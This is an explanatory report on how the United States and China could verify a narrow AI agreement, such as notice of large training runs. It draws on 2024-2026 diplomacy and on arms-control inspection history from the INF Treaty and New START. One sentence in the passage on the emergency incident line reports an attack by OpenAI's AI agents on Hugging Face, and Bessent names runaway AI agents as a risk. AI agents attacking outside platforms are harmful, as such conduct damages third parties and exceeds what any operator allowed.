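# Sovereignty and Verification in Narrow AI Agreements Between Two Rival States

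## What is a narrow bilateral AI agreement, and what has been agreed so far?

A narrow bilateral AI agreement is an arrangement in which two states accept one limited rule about artificial intelligence and each can check, to some degree, that the other keeps it. Suppose the United States and China promise to notify each other before anyone on their territory starts a training run, the computation that produces or improves an AI model, above a set size. A year later, China has sent two notices. American officials want to know whether there were only two such runs, and Chinese officials have the same doubt about the American count. Both governments want more than the other's word, but neither wants the other's engineers inspecting its data centres.

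The two countries have no such agreement. Between November 2024 and November 2026 they produced a statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting incidents and an understanding about military decisions. None of these limits AI training, and none came with a published means of verification.

### Training, compute and chips

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers find good values for the weights through training, in which a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer a question or perform a task.

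Both activities use compute, the amount of calculation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). Specialised chips such as Nvidia's H200 do this work. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H200 as the most advanced chip that China can buy under American licences. An H200 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, but a large run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, because chips are idle while data moves between them. If the two states set their compute threshold, the amount above which the rule applies, at 10^26 FLOP, a run at the threshold would take one chip about 2.5 × 10^11 seconds. That is 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months.

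That many chips need a data centre, a building or campus with its own power supply, cooling and fast cabling between the machines. With cooling and other equipment, 30,000 H200s would draw about 40 megawatts, and a facility of that size is hard to hide completely. But a notice rule is still hard to verify, because the same chips in the same building can do training one week and inference the next. A full data centre is therefore good evidence that a state could carry out a large training run, but not that it has.

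### Narrow, bilateral, verified

An agreement is narrow if it contains one rule and covers few activities. The notice rule covers training runs above the threshold, but not smaller runs, inference, the military use of finished models or the trade in chips.

An agreement is bilateral if it binds only two states. Each state is both a prover, whose activity the other checks, and a verifier, which checks the other's activity, so each must expect to grant the access it demands. The drafters must also decide where a bilateral rule stops applying. Companies can rent computing power in third countries, and AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. A notice rule that covered only runs on the two states' own territory would miss a run that a Chinese or American company carried out on rented machines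 in a third country.

Verification means that one state gathers and judges evidence about whether the other has complied. A notice by itself is only a declaration, but it gives the verifier something definite to test. The verification scope is the exact set of claims that the agreement allows the other side to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples: that certain chips are doing only inference, that the model running on them has passed particular tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in verification, but its examples are useful because each has a yes-or-no answer.

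### Four things that a state may want to keep

Governments that object to verification often cite sovereignty. The term covers at least four separate interests, and a verification scheme may harm one without affecting the others.

The most obvious concern is protecting secrets. According to Amodo, a verification scheme should keep the other side from seeing model weights, training and customer data, developers' test questions, and details of unrelated infrastructure. Governments also have their own secrets. Under an American executive order of June 2026, security agencies test advanced models against a secret benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the secrecy to a fear that a public threshold could expose what the United States can do in cyber attack and defence.

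A state may also want to keep its legal authority to decide who enters its territory, what its companies must disclose and which courts settle a dispute. This authority matters even before any foreign inspector arrives, because Washington could hardly promise Beijing notice of a private company's training run unless the company first had a duty to tell Washington. Asia Society describes American powers to monitor the most advanced models, or to control their release, as practically non-existent, and the June order only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

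The owner of a data centre expects to be able to repair and reconfigure it, update its software and switch it off. A monitoring device that the other side supplied, or that the owner is not allowed to open, takes away some of the owner's control, even if it never leaks a secret.

An agreement can also restrict a state's freedom to develop AI. A duty to give notice barely does so, since the state may still train whatever it likes, but a ceiling on the size of training runs does so directly. If two states agreed to such a ceiling and checked it only by satellite, no inspector would cross a border and nobody would attach anything to a machine, yet each state would have given up the right to build a larger model.

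### The record from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The statement covers only the use of nuclear weapons and does not limit which AI models either country can train.

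The Geneva channel did not outlast the change of American administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's staff, who were generalists from diplomacy and national security with neither technical expertise in the most advanced models nor authority over them. That may be right, though new administrations also drop their predecessors' projects for simpler reasons. Asia Society also finds that, in both capitals, the people with power are still not the people who know how to test models.

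President Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 produced a new dialogue on AI safety. China announced it as a formal outcome, but the United States had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society wrote about it. The dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations that Treasury Secretary Bessent leads, so he took charge of it, with a small staff and a department new to the subject.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI alongside trade in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first within the trade consultations, but the two countries had held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. Bessent told CNBC that the two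 sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents, and that he hoped for protocols on the main risks. He named runaway AI agents and non-state actors, as the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports. The line is presumably meant for incidents like the recent attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, which Bessent blamed on OpenAI's management in the same interview.

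Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight items. It records a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The American account, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two AI passages side by side.

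The two texts agree in substance, but their different vocabulary points to future trouble. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, whereas researchers normally use the term for systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by Axios, reports the White House's statement that the two sides had agreed to adopt the new term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. This mismatch does no harm in a promise to exchange views, but in a rule that applied only to certain systems, it would leave the parties unsure what they had promised. Berkowitz also points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

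The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to the Associated Press report published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), although some analysts thought the working-level arrangements were worthwhile. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. During the visit, Trump defended the freedom to develop AI, saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

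Bessent said on 10 November that the November dialogue in Shenzhen would cover methods of testing advanced models and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

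Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's own view and reports no agreement on military decisions. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

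The account of the agreement on military decisions comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. In AsiaOne's report, he described it in three different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing its route, while the last might cover only the opening of a campaign. At the end of the month, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

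It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate session. The Chinese readout of 19 November does not mention a separate session. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, still had a caption saying the round was due that month. Officials may well have met in Shenzhen without announcing it. If they did, no public account establishes what they discussed.

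### What either side could check

Verification matters more for some of these commitments than for others. A dialogue needs no verification, because each government knows whether the other attended. The incident channel is harder to verify, because a state that receives no warning cannot tell whether nothing happened or the other side did not report an incident.

The two promises of human control, over nuclear weapons and over major military operations, are the hardest to check. The relevant facts lie inside military command systems, which are among the last places either country would open to the other. Even with access, an inspector would need to know what counts as human involvement, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within two seconds is involved in some sense. Such promises can still be worth making, because leaders can use them to show their own officers what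 they expect, and the other side gains a standard to invoke. But they cannot give a suspicious rival much reason to change its own plans.

Employees of AI companies put verification tools on the agenda. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Amodo argues that such tools matter for a bilateral deal because rivals can slow down together only if each can see that the other has slowed, which requires technology as well as promises. Its engineers also want governments and companies to say which claims most need checking, because some of the tools would work for only one claim. The passages on AI that the two governments published after the September summit contain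 nothing about such tools.

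## Why does checking compliance cost a state some of its autonomy?

To prove that it has kept an agreement, a state must show its rival something it would otherwise keep private, and it cannot fully control what the rival learns. Suppose China wants to convince American officials that only two training runs on its territory passed the threshold last year. It could hand over records of how its other large data centres used their chips. These would help to settle the question, but they would also indicate how many chips China has, how often they fail and which sites drop commercial work when the army needs them. American planners could use that information to tighten export controls or, in a war, to choose targets. China could learn similar things from American records. This problem, in which access that reveals cheating also reveals things a rival can exploit, is called the transparency-security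 trade-off.

### Why rivals arm when an agreement would be cheaper

The term comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They begin by asking why rival states so seldom agree to limit their arms, when two rivals that race and finish level could have stayed level for much less money. The world's states spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output.

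Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse full access to inspectors because inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by opening its territory. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would see cheating as it began, and the other side could respond at once without having to trust anyone. States must therefore have another reason to refuse that much access.

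In their model, one state can secretly invest in arms, and the other can respond with an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. (Similar results hold when both states can arm.) An agreement deters cheating when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one period's investment produces the new weapon, W − V is how much better the armed state would do than under punishment, and k is the cost of the investment. On the left, S is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. The bracket is the probability that the cheating state loses this reward, either because the investment produces the weapon and this becomes known, or because monitors detect the attempt, which they do with probability τ. The factor δ discounts what happens one period later.

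The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies can meet it alone, the two states can sign an agreement without inspections. Otherwise, the arming state has to allow inspections, but too much transparency would give the monitoring state such a military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement. Avoiding this is the security requirement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the least transparency that deters cheating is no greater than the most that leaves the inspected state safe.

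If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see a violation immediately and respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would have lost nothing by signing. Coe and Vaynman therefore blame the scarcity of arms control on the other information that inspections reveal, rather than on distrust itself.

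How much inspectors can learn beyond what they came to check depends on what is near the site. A country with a free press, whose relevant sites belong to civilian firms, has fewer secrets for inspectors to discover by accident than a country whose army runs such sites. This difference made the United States favor inspections more than the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. The pattern may not fully apply to AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China is behind in foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and in the hardware to run advanced ones. If so, American companies have more valuable methods that inspections could expose, even though less of what surrounds them is secret.

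### What the historical cases show

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was then helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his bodyguard. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and their mistake contributed to the 2003 war. American officials could make the same mistake if China refused them entry to a data centre, since China might be protecting a hidden training run or something unrelated.

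Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies and newspapers could watch it happen. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked such limits, and Britain refused to admit them. The Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how little Britain had stockpiled. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. A state may therefore resist inspection to hide a weakness, and a government whose AI chips were often idle or broken might do the same.

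Some Cold War agreements became possible as monitoring changed. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, once the two sides could count missile silos by satellite. In the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same from Soviet inspectors. Narrower inspections led to the treaty of 1987. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting Soviet power. How severe the trade-off is therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about their own secrets.

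According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much of them the trade-off caused. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can also cite the risk of espionage as an excuse to reject it. This is less of a problem for the British case, where the evidence comes from internal cabinet papers rather than public statements. The Iraqi case is harder to judge, because if the United States wanted Saddam gone, it might have rejected even a perfectly verified agreement.

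In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, David Trachtenberg (2025) argues instead that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its adversaries want to upset the existing order. Opposed aims surely make bargaining harder, but rivalry alone cannot explain why Washington and Moscow failed to agree in 1964 and succeeded in 1972, since they were rivals both times.

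### Missiles, biotechnology and data centres

Satellites may not fully explain that success. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known bases. American analysts could tell them apart in photographs, and negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

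Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the military and civilian versions look like, whether they are developed separately, how states deploy them and how fast one can become the other. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A verifier needs more access when distinguishability is low, and that access does more damage when integration is high, because inspectors who look at one thing learn about many others. Vaynman and Volpe applied the two measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons.

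| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons since 1975 but has no standing system of verification. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group in Geneva that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

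Governments negotiated over a verification protocol, but it failed. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, attributes the failure partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, defence against biological attack and export controls. He adds that the technology made these disputes harder to settle. The same fermenter can make beer, a vaccine or a weapon. To tell which, an inspector would have to look closely at the process, which in a drug factory may be the company's most valuable secret.

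Two comparisons suggest that technology was not the whole cause. The chemical industry is also spread throughout the civilian economy, but armies have few uses for chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does provide for inspections, with limits that companies sought in order to protect trade secrets. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, finds that multilateral agreements have weaker verification than bilateral ones even when the weapons are equally dangerous. An agreement between only the United States and China would avoid the problem of having many parties.

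AI data centres are highly integrated, since one cluster of chips may serve scientific research, a commercial chatbot, an intelligence agency and the army. They also look hard to distinguish, because the same chips can switch between these users without any change to the building. In the appendix to their study, Vaynman and Volpe rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as highly integrated and hard to distinguish, but they leave them out of the 24 because neither is a weapon in itself. They expect attempts to control military AI to end up in the dead zone.

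A notice rule is easier to check than a ban on military AI. It applies to every training run above the threshold, so the verifier does not have to find out whether a run is military. It only has to distinguish a very large run from inference or many smaller runs. That is still difficult from outside, although a data centre itself is hard to hide. Daley therefore places computing between missiles and biotechnology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes more optimistically that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that the prospects are much poorer for detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

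The National Institute for Public Policy objects that AI is a general-purpose capability and that treating it as something to count and cap is a category error. This is a good argument against a treaty on AI as a whole, but a weaker one against a rule about chips and computation. Both can be counted, and the institute itself lists them among the inputs over which the two countries compete.

States can also change how they use a technology to make an agreement easier to verify. The two governments could agree, for example, to carry out their largest training runs only at sites that do no military work. Inspectors there would see fewer unrelated secrets, but each government would lose some freedom over how it used its own chips. Coe and Vaynman describe an extreme version of this bargain. The powers of the 1920s could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning the manufacture of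 all motor vehicles, but this would have deprived civilians of them too.

### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can be incompatible. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if the other side catches it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating brings 10(1 − p) − 40p on average. This falls to zero when p is 0.2, so the chance of detection must be at least 20 per cent to remove the average gain from cheating.

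Let t be the amount of access, from 0 for none to 1 for everything the verifier could ask to see, and suppose that access gives a detection chance of 0.5t. Then t must be at least 0.4. But access also exposes secrets, at a cost of 20t to the state that grants it, and the agreement is worth only 6 to that state. It will accept a t of 0.3 at most. At 0.4 it would give up 8 to gain 6. No agreement exists, even though both states would benefit from one if access exposed nothing else. (In Coe and Vaynman's model the ceiling comes from the verifier's temptation to exploit what it learns, but it rules out agreements in the same way.)

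Now suppose the two states install a filter, such as a device that passes on only a yes or no. Exposure falls to 10t, the ceiling rises to 0.6, and both states would accept any level of access from 0.4 to 0.6.

Such a filter must provide what Daley calls filterability. The parties must be able to separate the compliance answer from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. This builds on the idea of demonstrable control in Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). The host can decide which rooms a human inspector enters, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking at other things there or establish what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera has a known field of view and resolution. A drone or an AI system for analysing images is harder to control demonstrably than either, because its owner could prove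 its limits only by revealing how it works, which may also be a military secret. Vaynman therefore expects familiar tools to remain useful and suggests that rivals develop new ones together.

In the example, the inspected state's confidence in the filter matters as much as the filter's quality. If that state thinks there is an even chance that the device secretly passes on everything, it expects an exposure of 15t, and the range shrinks to a single point at 0.4. With any more doubt, no agreement is possible, even if the device works perfectly. Cryptographic filters may eventually provide the necessary confidence. Daley reports that recent work has reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it a conjecture that filtering would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

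### When better tools make agreement harder

Daley's main claim is that AI turns the trade-off into a feedback loop. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival's AI combined them with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them again five years later with the tools available then. A state that fears this provides less data, which leaves the verifier less certain about compliance, so it asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement also use the uncertainty to demand a stricter standard. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has described the role of such opponents in nuclear verification. Meeting the stricter standard requires still more intrusive monitoring, which increases the state's original fear.

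Better analysis by the verifier could end the filtered agreement in the example. Suppose access t now gives a detection chance of 0.8t, but the same analysis extracts so much more from the filtered data that exposure rises to 30t. The verifier then needs access of only 0.25, less than before, but the inspected state will grant at most 0.2, so the two can no longer agree.

| Case | Detection | Exposure | t at least | t at most |
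|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.5t | 20t | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Filter | 0.5t | 10t | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Better analysis defeats the filter | 0.8t | 30t | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Better analysis, filter holds | 0.8t | 10t | 0.25 | 0.6 |

Better tools make agreement harder only when they increase exposure by a larger proportion than detection. If access gives detection at a rate d and exposure at a rate e, then t must be between 0.2/d and 6/e, so an agreement exists whenever e/d is 30 or less. The ratio is 40 with no filter, 20 with the filter and 37.5 when better analysis defeats the filter. The better tools therefore rule out the agreement that the filter made possible, but they still leave the two states slightly closer to an agreement than they were with the old tools and no filter. With detection at 0.8t, exposure could rise to 24t before an agreement became impossible.

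Better tools would widen the range most clearly if the filter kept working. When a device can report only a yes or a no, better analysis can extract little more from its output, and in the example the range grows to between 0.25 and 0.6. Tools that need no access also help. If satellites alone gave a 10 per cent chance of detection, the verifier would need a t of only 0.2, and even the unfiltered agreement would become possible. Satellites can expose secrets too, but they do so whether or not there is an agreement. Vaynman adds that concealment technology helps if it hides secrets unrelated to the agreement but does harm if it hides violations. On balance, Vaynman judged in 2021 that small satellites would make agreements more likely and that AI would make them less likely.

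Daley argues that the loop exists but has not measured it. The opposite happened in the missile talks of the 1980s, when fear of espionage led Washington to lower its demands. States can therefore avoid the loop, at least when their leaders want an agreement enough to overrule the people who ask for more. But stored data is still a danger, because an agreement that is safe to sign today could become unsafe as analysis improves. Daley recommends limiting how long the verifier may keep data, which would reduce that danger if the inspected state could confirm the deletion.

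### When there is no bargain to verify

All of this assumes that both states want some agreement. Alex Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, warns against starting with enforcement before asking why adversaries negotiate at all. Daley likewise argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in AI restraint. If the agreement in the example were worth 0 instead of 6, the inspected state would accept no exposure, so a filter that only reduced exposure would not help. If a secret training run were worth 20 instead of 10, detection would have to reach 33 per cent, which would require a t of 0.67, more than even the filtered agreement allows.

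AI could plausibly fail in both ways. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a burden that both sides would gladly avoid, but a large training run may also produce a model that earns money and speeds up research. Vaynman and Volpe similarly say that competition in semiconductors and computers can benefit both sides, so states have had little reason to limit these technologies. And a government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has a strong motive to hide its progress.

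A notice rule requires much less than a limit, and in return each state gets earlier warning of what the other is doing. Daley thinks this could appeal to both governments as long as neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. If either did, the state that was behind would still welcome the warnings, but the leader would have no reason to give them.

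## How did earlier arms treaties limit what inspectors could see?

For decades, American and Soviet negotiators balanced transparency against security mostly by limiting what inspectors could look at. At a rocket plant in Utah, Soviet officers measured vehicles with a tape but never entered the plant. At missile bases, inspectors counted warheads through covers. Physicists have since designed an instrument that compares two warheads without recording the shape of either. Each method relied on some property of missiles or warheads that computers may not share.

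### Watching the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect in June 1988, banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. The plant in the closed city of Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 continued to assemble a legal missile, the SS-25. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two were hard to tell apart because they had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. American inspectors had to detect such differences inside a closed canister, while the Soviet Union had good reason to show them as little else as possible of one of its newest missiles.

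Soviet negotiators proposed the solution, which was to let up to 30 Americans live beside the plant, watch its exits day and night and patrol the perimeter, but not enter. When a railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile came out, the Americans could weigh it, measure it and scan it to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister at random and look inside with the cap off.

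Even eight openings a year can deter cheating. If, hypothetically, 80 canisters left the plant each year and four held SS-20s, inspectors opening canisters at random would have a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one SS-20 in the first year and a 72 per cent chance over three years. A single smuggled missile would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one missile would hardly have changed the military balance.

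In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists, between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through its gates each week. The Americans had to declare any vehicle large enough to hold a Pershing II first stage, and the inspectors used a tape and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. American escorts went everywhere with the inspectors, in one general's words, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

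By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed all the missiles that the treaty covered, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. A year after inspections began, however, the imaging system at Votkinsk was still not working, and the US government did not regard the monitoring as fully operational without it. Inspectors had the right to watch the gates there for at most 13 years. Long after that right had lapsed, the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russian officials replied that it could not fly far enough to violate the treaty, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (2020). The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Inspectors at Votkinsk could not have settled the dispute, because it was about the missile's range, which they could not determine by measuring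 its size.

The size limit would transfer easily to AI. Soviet inspectors did not examine cargo too small to be a missile stage, so most of the plant's business stayed private. A notice rule would similarly ignore runs below 10^26 FLOP. A closed list of permitted equipment would transfer too. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the devices that inspectors could install at a monitored site under the later START I treaty, so the host knew in advance what they could record.

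Gate inspections are poorly suited to AI. A missile is useless until it leaves the factory, and it can leave only by road or rail. A training run produces a file of weights, which can be used inside the building, carried out on a portable drive or sent over the same cable that carries a chatbot's answers. Chips arrive by lorry, so inspectors at a gate could count them entering and leaving, but they would learn only the site's computing capacity.

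### Counting what a rival declares

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers (missiles and bombers), and 800 launchers in total. Warheads are hard to count because they sit inside the nose of a missile and their design is among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

The treaty's counting rules avoided part of this difficulty. The parties counted the warheads mounted on each missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The bomber rule was inaccurate. US bombers added only a few dozen warheads to the treaty's total, although the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for them. But inspectors could check the bomber total by counting aircraft, without entering the bunkers where the weapons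 were stored.

The United States and Russia exchanged full sets of data twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, as Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the host covered its warheads before opening the nose. The inspectors could count the covered objects but could not see what was under the covers. If the count differed from the declared number, they had found an error or a violation.

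New START dropped the permanent monitors that START I had placed at missile factories. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the monitors were expensive and that the two countries had come to trust each other more. The lighter system worked for about nine years. buzb.uz's *New START expires* counts more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications.

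The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was not complying with the treaty. A month later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States responded by withholding its own and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits.

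Without inspectors, American analysts had to rely on national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence), with which they could rule out a large violation but not a small one. They found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year without verification, but President Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to an extension, neither of which had to do with how well the inspections had worked.

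An AI agreement could combine declarations with spot checks, as earlier arms treaties did. Each government would have to declare the serial number and location of every chip covered by the agreement, and inspectors would check the list by visiting a few sites of their choice. The parties could also adopt a deliberately crude counting rule, such as treating any site with more than 30,000 covered chips as having carried out a notifiable run unless its owner could show otherwise. This rule would overstate the number of runs, but the verifier would not have to establish what every chip had done.

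New START's method of counting does not work for checking what chips are doing, because a chip can switch from training to inference in minutes, while the number of warheads on a missile will probably stay the same for days. Visits alone would not help much. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

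Unrelated disputes can also disrupt inspections that depend on visits. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, and it could just as easily send American inspectors home from its data centres for the same reasons. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will work on each other's territory in the near future.

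### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Inspectors can count covered objects without knowing whether the objects are warheads. This hardly mattered for deployed missiles, since a state gains little by mounting dummies that count towards its limit. It would matter in a treaty on dismantling warheads, because a state could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. An inspector could expose a fake by measuring how radiation passes through it, but the same measurement on a real warhead would reveal its design.

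Engineers first tried to solve this problem with information barriers. A detector takes the secret measurement, a computer inside a sealed unit analyses it, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. The host has to be sure that the unit cannot store or transmit what it measures, and the inspector has to be sure that it does not show green for every object, even though the host has probably had custody of it before the inspection. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection equipment more complex, and so harder for either side to trust.

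The parties also have to decide what test an object must pass. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a test of agreed attributes, such as whether an object contained more than a minimum mass of plutonium. A host that knows the minimum can build a fake that just passes. The alternative is to compare the object with a template, a warhead the inspector already believes is genuine. An inspector might get a template by choosing a warhead from a deployed missile.

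*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a method that uses a template but never records the secret measurement. It relies on detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so both sides can read the result without electronics.

1. The two sides agree on the strength of a neutron beam. With nothing in its way, the beam would leave 1,200 bubbles in each detector.
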